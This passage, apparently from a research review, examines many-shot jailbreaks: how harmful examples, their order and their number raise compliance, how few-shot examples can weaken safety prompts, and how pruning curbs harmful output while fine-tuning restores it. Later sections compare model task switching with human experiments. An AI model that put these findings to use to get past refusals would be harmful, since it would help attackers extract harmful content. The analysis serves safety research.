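A many-shot jailbreak contains two patterns at once. The assistant answers harmful requests, and it also simply does whatever the user asks. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated the two by mixing the harmful examples with harmless ones, in which the assistant gives a helpful answer to an ordinary request. They compared three hypotheses:

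- Only the total number of examples matters, because the model learns that the assistant always complies.
- Only the number of harmful examples matters, because the model already answers harmless requests and learns nothing from more of them.
- Both numbers matter, and harmless examples may make harmful replies either more or less likely.

Researchers tested four models with up to 128 examples, presented as earlier turns of the conversation, and measured the share of 1,404 harmful requests that each model answered without refusing. With no examples, the share was 10.3 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, 15.7 percent for OLMo-3.1-32B, 22.4 percent for Gemma-4-31B and 33.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

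The first hypothesis failed. With the total number of examples held fixed, Llama, OLMo and Gemma generally complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose. GPT-OSS's compliance rate changed very little, although the differences were statistically significant in the longer prompts.

To separate the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel held the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They fitted the results with this formula:

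log odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁·log(harmful examples + 1) + β₂·log(harmless examples + 1)

If β₂ is zero, harmless examples have no effect. The last column shows, for each β₂, how adding 31 harmless examples to a prompt changes the odds of compliance.

| Model | β₂ | Effect of harmless examples | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | Less harmful compliance | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | Less harmful compliance | 0.54 |
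| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | Not significant | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Slightly more harmful compliance | 1.12 |

The drop in compliance that harmless examples caused in Gemma and Llama is hard to explain by copying, since the assistant complies in every example. The harmless examples also came first in the prompt, so they did not push the harmful ones further from the final request. Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful answers are evidence of a helpful and harmless assistant, and that such an assistant would refuse the harmful request. In Llama, a prompt with 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples produced about 10 points less compliance than a prompt with no examples. This supports their explanation for Gemma and Llama, but OLMo and GPT-OSS did not behave the same way.

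Training can change the effect of harmless examples. Dai and Patel tested OLMo after each stage of its training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, 31 harmless examples raised the odds of harmful compliance by about 38 percent (β₂ = +0.092). The effect was no longer detectable after preference training with DPO, and it did not return after the final stage of reinforcement learning. In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, preference training also improved OLMo's resistance to contrary replies more than any other stage did. Preference training seems to have stopped the model from treating general helpfulness as a reason to answer harmful requests. But the finished model still learned from harmful examples, which raised its compliance.

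The order of the examples also mattered. With 32 of each kind, Llama, OLMo and Gemma complied most when the harmful examples came last. Putting them first reduced compliance by about 13 points in OLMo, 19 in Llama and 35 in Gemma. Putting them in the middle reduced it by about as much, so compliance depended on whether any harmful examples were close to the final request. A formula that only counts examples cannot explain this pattern. The pattern fits the discount for older evidence that Gupta and colleagues found with coin flips, but interference from recent replies would look much the same.

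These changes hardly affected GPT-OSS. Its compliance stayed low at every length, and changing the order moved it by only one or two points. Its starting rate was not far below OLMo's, so training may have flattened its slope and not just lowered its starting point. Alternatively, the 10 percent of requests that GPT-OSS answered may have been borderline ones that it would always answer, while its odds of answering the rest may have been so low that 128 examples were too few to show any movement. Measuring log probabilities, as Anil and colleagues did, would distinguish between these explanations. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained the model against many-shot attacks, but they have no direct evidence of this.

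Some more recent commercial models are still vulnerable. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that, in every model tested with prompts combining text and images, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5, attacks succeeded more often as the number of harmful examples grew. Success also rose with the share of examples that were harmful. The paper interprets this as harmless examples acting as counter-evidence. But a larger share can also mean more harmful examples, so Dai and Patel's test, which kept that number fixed, is better evidence of the effect of harmless examples.

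### Examples of refusals and written safety instructions

In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether good examples strengthen a model's refusals. They used two kinds of system prompt. A role prompt told the model that it was a safe and harmless assistant, and a task prompt told it to give safe responses and refuse harmful requests. They then added three examples, either harmless questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals, and attacked the models with six standard jailbreaks, none of them many-shot. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of safe replies on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The averages cover all five rows.

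| Model | Role, harmless examples | Role, refusals | Task, harmless examples | Task, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |
| Average | +0.1 | −0.9 | −6.6 | −8.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts, but the claim about role prompts is doubtful. Their average gain of about two points for role prompts excludes the reasoning version of Qwen3, which they include in the averages for task prompts. The gain disappears when that model is included. Across all four of their sets of requests, the average change for role prompts was also slightly negative (−0.6 points with harmless examples and −0.9 with refusals), and it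 varied widely.

The harm to task prompts is more consistent, though it also varies by model. Wang and colleagues argue that it occurs because extra text leaves less attention for the instruction. But the role prompt was about as long as the task prompt and in the same place, so extra text should have weakened both. It is also odd that three refusals could make a model less likely to refuse. Whatever the cause, a developer cannot assume that good examples will cancel out bad ones.

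The reasoning version of Qwen3 did worse than the standard version under every defence, and examples always made it less safe. Written reasoning helped models resist contrary replies in Camassa and Shiller's experiment, but that experiment involved nothing harmful, so the benefit may not carry over to jailbreaks.

### Removing the ability instead

Training a model to refuse leaves it able to write a harmful reply. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tried to remove that ability by setting a small number of weights to zero, which is called pruning. For each weight W, they calculated a score:

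score = W × (rate at which the loss changes as W changes)

The loss is the negative log probability of a harmful reply, so a strongly negative score means that removing the weight should make the reply less likely. They removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those important for ordinary tasks. The removed weights made up at most 0.001 percent of the model, or about 80,000 out of eight billion.

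They then ran many-shot jailbreaks with up to 256 examples. A classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to replies that gave specific help with the harmful request.

| Examples | Llama 8B | Llama 8B, pruned | Qwen 14B | Qwen 14B, pruned | Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.001 | 0.078 | 0.006 | 0.103 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.004 | 0.144 | 0.016 | 0.143 | 0.039 |
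| 8 | 0.136 | 0.078 | 0.153 | 0.015 | 0.150 | 0.044 |
| 16 | 0.218 | 0.245 | 0.171 | 0.018 | 0.150 | 0.037 |
| 32 | 0.303 | 0.282 | 0.176 | 0.015 | 0.158 | 0.036 |
| 256 | 0.425 | 0.239 | 0.286 | 0.021 | 0.240 | 0.013 |

In the two pruned Qwen models, the score barely changed as examples were added. In Llama, pruning worked with four examples but had failed completely by 16, although the score then levelled off below that of the original model. Pruning therefore nearly stopped the effect of examples in the Qwen models but only delayed and limited it in Llama.

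The Qwen models may still have been learning from the examples even though their curves were flat. Orgad and colleagues found that pruned models often produced garbled or off-topic text in these tests, which would have counted as a successful jailbreak if only refusals were tallied. The examples may still have moved the model away from refusing, but it could no longer produce anything useful to the attacker. In Anil and colleagues' terms, this resembles a higher K more than a lower α.

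The study also suggests that training changes more than the starting point. Orgad and colleagues found it much easier in assistants than in pretrained models to prune away harmful replies with little damage to other abilities. In OLMo 3, this separation became clear once DPO began, even when they had disabled refusal. Training had therefore reorganised how the model produces harmful text, but it had not made the model safe. Pruning did not erase the knowledge either, since fine-tuning a pruned model on 30 harmful examples largely restored its ability to answer harmful requests.

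### The cost of ignoring examples

A model that did not learn from any examples in its prompt would be safe from many-shot jailbreaks but much less useful. It could not pick up a format from three sample replies or a new labelling scheme from a list of examples. Anil and colleagues warned that if many-shot jailbreaks use the same internal mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning, it may be hard to block the jailbreaks without damaging that learning. Shortening the context window would also prevent the attack, but users could no longer work with long documents.

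Ackerman and Panickssery's results suggest that the damage can be small. Their fine-tuned model was as good as the original at learning to label digits as odd or even from up to 64 examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Its score on a standard test of conversation fell only slightly, from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10. But in long ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one. Orgad and colleagues found clearer damage from pruning, which hurt instruction-following most and led to more refusals of harmless questions, including some about personal finance.

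A model does seem able to separate useful from harmful learning within a single reply. Dai and Patel put the word "Answer:" at the start of every example and checked whether the models copied it. Llama used it in 87 percent of its refusals, so it had learned the format from the examples while declining the request. Gemma rarely copied "Answer:". When the examples began with an offer to help instead, Gemma copied the offer in 52 percent of the replies where it complied and in almost none of its refusals.

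The hardest cases are harmless tasks that involve harmful text. A company that moderates online messages might show a model fifty correctly labelled threats, and the model has to learn from them without becoming more willing to write threats. Digit labelling is too different from this task to show whether a defence would interfere with it. Pruning might interfere, because Orgad and colleagues' pruned models often refused to say whether a request was harmful, although they could still do so when the researchers supplied the first words of the answer.

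## How far does the comparison with human task switching hold?

The experiments on people suggest what to look for in a language model, whether or not the model has anything like a human task set. The table restates six human effects as predictions about a model's answers.

| Effect in people | Matching prediction for a model | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drops just after a switch | A question is harder after exchanges from another task | Confirmed, though some models and pairs of tasks show no drop |
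| The drop fades within a few trials | A few examples of the new task restore performance | Mixed: recovery starts quickly but can stay incomplete |
| Some cost survives preparation | A model that plans for the new task before seeing the question still does worse | Not tested |
| Switching to the stronger task costs more | Returning to the better-practised task causes the larger loss | Tentatively contradicted, but no test is clean |
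| More rules lead to more neglect | Extra rules make a model miss others, even if the extra ones never apply | Partly confirmed, for rules that do apply |
| A reminder restores performance | Repeating the instruction brings the model back to it | Confirmed for some models only |

### Evidence for the six predictions

The evidence for the first row comes mainly from conversations that Gupta et al. and Kawarada et al. switched from one task to another. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit et al., 2026) studied fading by training small models to predict the output of a hidden function from examples. The models saw up to 20 examples of a linear function, then up to 20 of a quadratic one, and had to predict one more quadratic output.

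The more linear examples came first, the larger the error. Quadratic examples reduced it, and the first few helped most. Models trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest. Those trained on both in random order recovered least, and after a long run of linear examples, further quadratic ones barely helped them. This may be reasonable given their training, because Rød and colleagues never changed the function partway through a training sequence.

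Switching to the stronger task usually harms people's performance more than switching to the weaker one, but the evidence from models suggests the opposite. Rød and colleagues found that models trained last on quadratic functions made larger errors after switching to linear functions than after switching to quadratic ones, although quadratic functions were presumably their stronger task. But the study compared total errors, not the increase caused by the switch, and a model that had partly forgotten linear functions would do badly on them anyway. Kawarada and colleagues found that switching from text to images did more harm than the reverse, which also differs from the human pattern if text is the stronger task. Neither result is strong evidence against the comparison, because Yeung and Monsell could reverse the asymmetry in people.

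No published study appears to test whether a model still performs worse after switching tasks if it has prepared for the new one. Written reasoning is the closest thing a model has to preparation, but in existing experiments it starts after the question appears, whereas Rogers and Monsell gave people time to prepare beforehand. A researcher could announce the next task, have the model write out that task's rule, and only then show the question. The control would be an equally long preparation for a task that had not changed.

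Mittal's results on the number of rules point in the expected direction, but every added rule in that test applied. The test therefore doesn't cover Duncan and colleagues' more distinctive finding, which concerned rules that people knew they wouldn't need. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) adds unrelated jobs to its prompts, such as counting how often the word "the" appears. The model has to do those jobs, so they test the effect of extra work rather than extra rules.

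Reminders have helped unevenly. Restating the brief made one of Kruthof's models more faithful to it and left another almost unchanged.

### Card sorting

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, each card shows some number of coloured shapes. A person sorts the cards one at a time, hears only whether each choice was right, and has to work out whether to sort by number, colour or shape. After a while the rule changes without warning. Psychologists are especially interested in perseverative errors, in which people keep using the old rule.

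In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a written version of the card-sorting test to open-weight models, mostly from 2024. Each model sorted 102 cards, and each rule lasted 10 to 15 turns. The table shows results for the largest text model in each family when given instructions close to those people receive.

| | Correct | Used the previous rule | Other errors |
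|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 31% | 9% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 4% | 65% |
| Qwen2 72B | 32% | 8% | 60% |
| Healthy adults | 77% | 12% | 9% |

A model that picked one of the three rules at random on every card would be right about a third of the time, so these models had learned almost nothing from the feedback. That also explains why they made fewer perseverative errors than people, since a model has to adopt a rule before it can get stuck on it. Adding an explicit strategy to the prompt raised accuracy to between 41 and 50 percent.

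The same models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven, so poor memory was not the problem. The models did worse when they had to ignore something. In one test, the middle letter of a row determined the answer. When the letters around it pointed to the opposite answer, the models were right 40 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 93 to 96 percent for people.

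Reasoning before answering raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on these conflicting rows from 47 to 91 percent, and raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights from 64 to 98.5 percent. It helped little with card sorting, where the reasoning version of Llama did no better than the standard one and Qwen3-8B reached at most 53 percent. In one passage, Qwen wrote that its last choice had been correct and then that the rule might have changed, despite the prompt's instruction to keep any rule that was working.

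Newer models do much better. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 11 people. In its version of the test, the rule changes after five correct answers in a row. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of cards it took, so someone who needs eight cards scores 0.63. People averaged 0.78, or 0.84 when they could look back at their earlier choices, as the models could. Many of the models scored in the human range.

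The weaker models still had trouble when the cards were pictures, and they made most of their errors after finding the right rule. Some abandoned it for no reason, and others went back to a rule that feedback had already ruled out. Adding a fourth possible rule made both errors more common. When Haznitrama and colleagues restated the model's current guess and the latest feedback on every turn, performance tended to improve, but the gain was not quite statistically significant, even in the hardest version.

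A model could score well and still have difficulty with different things than people did. Across this test and two others, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's patterns of strengths and weaknesses about as closely as people matched each other. The other eight models' patterns had little correlation with people's, or a negative one.

So far, card sorting is also a poor guide to how well models switch tasks in conversation. Scores on the harder written version correlated only 0.24 with scores on the test by Gupta and colleagues. Ten models are too few to rule out a common ability behind both, but the result gives no support for one.

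### Tools that stop working

An agent can face a similar problem when a tool it relies on fails. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents a series of scheduling tasks and three groups of tools that could each do the job, but only one group worked at a time. The working group changed without notice after turn 15. After turn 40, Ye copied each session and continued it in three ways: the same group kept working, the original group worked again, or a group that had never worked before started working. This design isolates the effect of the change because all three copies have the same history.

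The table shows how often the agents completed the task over the next 25 turns, averaged over 16 sessions per model.

| Model | Same group kept working | Original group worked again | New group took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Every model had the most trouble with the new group. GPT-5.5 did best, but it did so by calling several groups on the same turn, so it often got the right tool along with some useless ones. DeepSeek tended to pick one group early in a session and keep using it, whether or not it still worked.

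MiMo persisted in a different way. It seems to have kept preferring the tools it had used first, even after they had failed for 25 turns. It made only 40 percent of its calls to the second group when that group kept working, but 82 percent to the original group when that group worked again. Giving older evidence less weight, as in the discount that fitted models' predictions of coin flips, would lead to the opposite preference.

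This looks more like Luchins's water jars than like the brief drop in performance after switching between judgements about digits. The agent's task stays the same while the method that works changes, and the agent can keep using an old method for dozens of turns. But Ye warns against calling every wrong choice perseveration, because some agents never settled on the old group and may still have been exploring.

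Ye then added an instruction to reuse whatever had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. Ye calculated each score by multiplying the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change, so an agent that sent half its calls there after each of two changes would score 0.25. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. It hardly affected MiMo, which went from 0.13 to 0.15, or Gemini, which went from 0.25 to 0.32. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently change tools promptly but did not do so by default. Being told the policy was not enough for MiMo and Gemini. This resembles goal neglect, although Ye did not check whether they could still state the policy.

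### Doing the wrong task from the start

A model can also fail a test of control because it misunderstands the test. In an n-back task, people see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter n steps earlier. An earlier study found that GPT-3.5 did much worse when n was two or three than when it was one, and concluded that its working memory was limited to about three items.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, had models name the two letters they were comparing. After the letters F, K, F, a model doing the 2-back task should compare the last F with the first F. If it compares the last F with K, it is doing the 1-back task instead. The table shows how often three models named the right letter.

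| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Qwen was given instructions and a full worked example for the 2-back task, but it did the 1-back task almost perfectly throughout. Even with feedback after every letter, it couldn't get two correct answers in a row in ten short practice rounds. A person who did this would seem to have misunderstood the instructions, and nobody would take their score as a measure of memory.

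Gemma, by contrast, usually began with the right task, 2-back, but about halfway through the 24 letters it was doing 1-back more often. To test whether its own mistakes caused this drift, Hu and Lewis replaced its early answers with ones that fitted the 1-back task. The more answers they replaced, the more Gemma continued with 1-back. Correct early answers had a much weaker effect on later ones.

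So although both models did poorly on the same test, only Gemma's drift is good evidence of interference from earlier replies. The first card-sorting results are open to the same doubt as Qwen's low score. Before attributing a failure to neglect or interference, a researcher needs to show that the model can do the task when nothing competes with it.

### The Stroop task and trained habits

In the Stroop task, the best-known test of whether people can suppress a habit, participants name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models a text version, with a written label in place of coloured ink, and compared the results with published human data. When word and colour conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent and the models' from 93 to 56. The models answered with the word itself on 38 percent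 of conflicting trials, compared with 4 percent for people.

Models and people err in the same direction, but by very different amounts. Larger models came closer to people on this test. In the nine models with at least 27 billion weights, the drop was only about four points larger than in people, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. On the n-back task, both people and models were more likely to report a false match when the same letter had appeared nearby, but models also reported a match for 33 percent of ordinary letters, compared with 7 percent for people. That excess did not shrink in the larger models. Hou and colleagues conclude that an effect in the same direction does not establish a shared mechanism.

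Suketu Patel and colleagues found a larger failure when they showed models pictures of lists of coloured words, according to *AI fails classic attention test* (PNAS Nexus, 2026). When the words' meanings conflicted with their colours, GPT-4o named 91 percent of the colours correctly in lists of 5 words, 57 percent in lists of 10 and 15 percent in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words, then fell to 24 percent at 40. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results.

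When some of the words matched their colours, accuracy on the conflicting words fell to nearly zero. This resembles Kane and Engle's experiment, in which some people slipped into reading the words. But a model given a picture of 40 words also has to track which colour belongs to which word. If it can't, reading the words is the easiest way to produce a plausible list. People in the usual experiment don't have this problem because they see one word at a time.

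A model's habit of reading a word one way can also interfere with a new definition in the prompt. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) measured this interference by giving familiar words new meanings. In models with one to two billion weights, the usual meaning interfered under all four ways of presenting the definition, most strongly when the prompt presented it as the rule of a game. Interference was greater when the new meaning was arbitrary than when it was the opposite of the usual one.

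In all these tests, an old habit interferes with a new instruction, whereas in a many-shot jailbreak, new examples override an old habit of refusing. The closest human result is that people read words more slowly just after naming colours, but the delay is a fraction of a second and they still read the words correctly. No task-switching experiment has made people lose a strong habit the way 256 examples can make a model stop refusing. The French replies in the museum case fit neither pattern, because the instruction and the examples are both new.

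### What a model does not share with a person

People have to remember an instruction, and they may forget it while doing something else. A model can attend to the original words again for every token it writes. If it breaks an instruction that is still in its context window, the cause must be how much weight it gives those words or how it uses them. Human goal neglect may involve a similar failure to use the instruction, but some of what looks like neglect in people is just forgetting, which can rarely explain the model's failure in this case.

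Time also affects people and language models differently. Rogers and Monsell found that the switch cost shrank when they lengthened the gap before the next trial. If a visitor to the museum waits an hour before asking the next question, the chatbot receives the same text as if the visitor had asked at once, unless the software adds the time. The pause itself can't weaken the influence of the French replies. Only new text can do that, and it also gives the model something else to follow.

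Only the text of the conversation carries over from one turn to the next. Software often stores a model's earlier computations to save time, but the model could recompute them from the text. An experimenter can therefore remove the influence of the French replies by deleting them, or rerun the same conversation with a single word changed. Psychologists cannot remove the influence of a previous trial on a human participant. In this respect, theories of human task switching are easier to test on models than on people.

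People can stop thinking about an interruption once it ends, but a model's record of it stays in the prompt unless something removes it. *Switch-SWE* (2026) had coding agents leave an unfinished job, work on others and come back. The resumed work alone used 1.41 to 2.95 times as many tokens as doing the entire job without interruption, though the agents did not consistently make more calls to the model. Rereading the interruption at every step is a likely reason, but the token totals don't distinguish this from longer replies.

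### An experiment that could decide

The comparison is still useful despite these differences. Gilbert and Shallice's model of the switch cost uses only units that compete and keep some of their activity, and a theory of that kind could describe a system that works quite differently from a brain. The human experiments have also helped researchers decide what to vary in their tests of language models. Ye's test showed that two models with similar scores can fail in different ways, which an ordinary benchmark of tool use would not have revealed.

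A plain statistical account makes many of the same predictions. If a model treats everything in its context as evidence about what comes next, and gives recent text more weight, it will do worse just after a switch, improve as examples of the new task accumulate, and respond to a reminder. Confirming those rows of the table therefore does not show that ideas such as inertia and suppression explain anything the statistical account doesn't.

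Stronger control over which task to do may make switching between tasks harder. In *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control* (2022), a simulated network did worse when tasks alternated than when each came in a long run. Weakening the signal indicating the current task removed this disadvantage, and the network still did well on long runs. By analogy, a more forceful instruction for one task should make it harder for a language model to switch to the next. But the model may also treat a forceful instruction as more likely to remain in effect, so a statistical account could explain that result too.

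Backward inhibition, the slower return to a task left recently, offers a sharper test. A developer could tell the museum chatbot to answer in one language for ten turns, then another, and so on, with correct replies throughout. The two versions would contain the same exchanges and differ only in the order of the first two blocks:

| Order of languages | If recent text counts more | If the model suppresses a task when it leaves it |
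|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Russian, French, then Russian | Returning to Russian is easier | Returning to Russian is harder |
| Russian, Spanish, French, then Russian | Returning to Russian is harder | Returning to Russian is easier |

The researcher would measure the log odds of a Russian reply to the first question after the final switch. They would vary the length of the blocks, and would rotate the languages so that a model's general preference for one of them could not produce the result.

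If the model did worse at returning to Russian in the first order, copying and recency could not explain it, since both favour the language used more recently. A statistical explanation would still be possible, because the model might have learned from its training text that writers seldom go straight back to something they have just left. Researchers could test this by training small models, like those of Rød and colleagues, on sequences in which every task is equally likely to come next, however recently it last appeared. If those models also did worse at returning to a task they had just left, that would be strong evidence for suppression, because nothing in their training would have made a return less likely.
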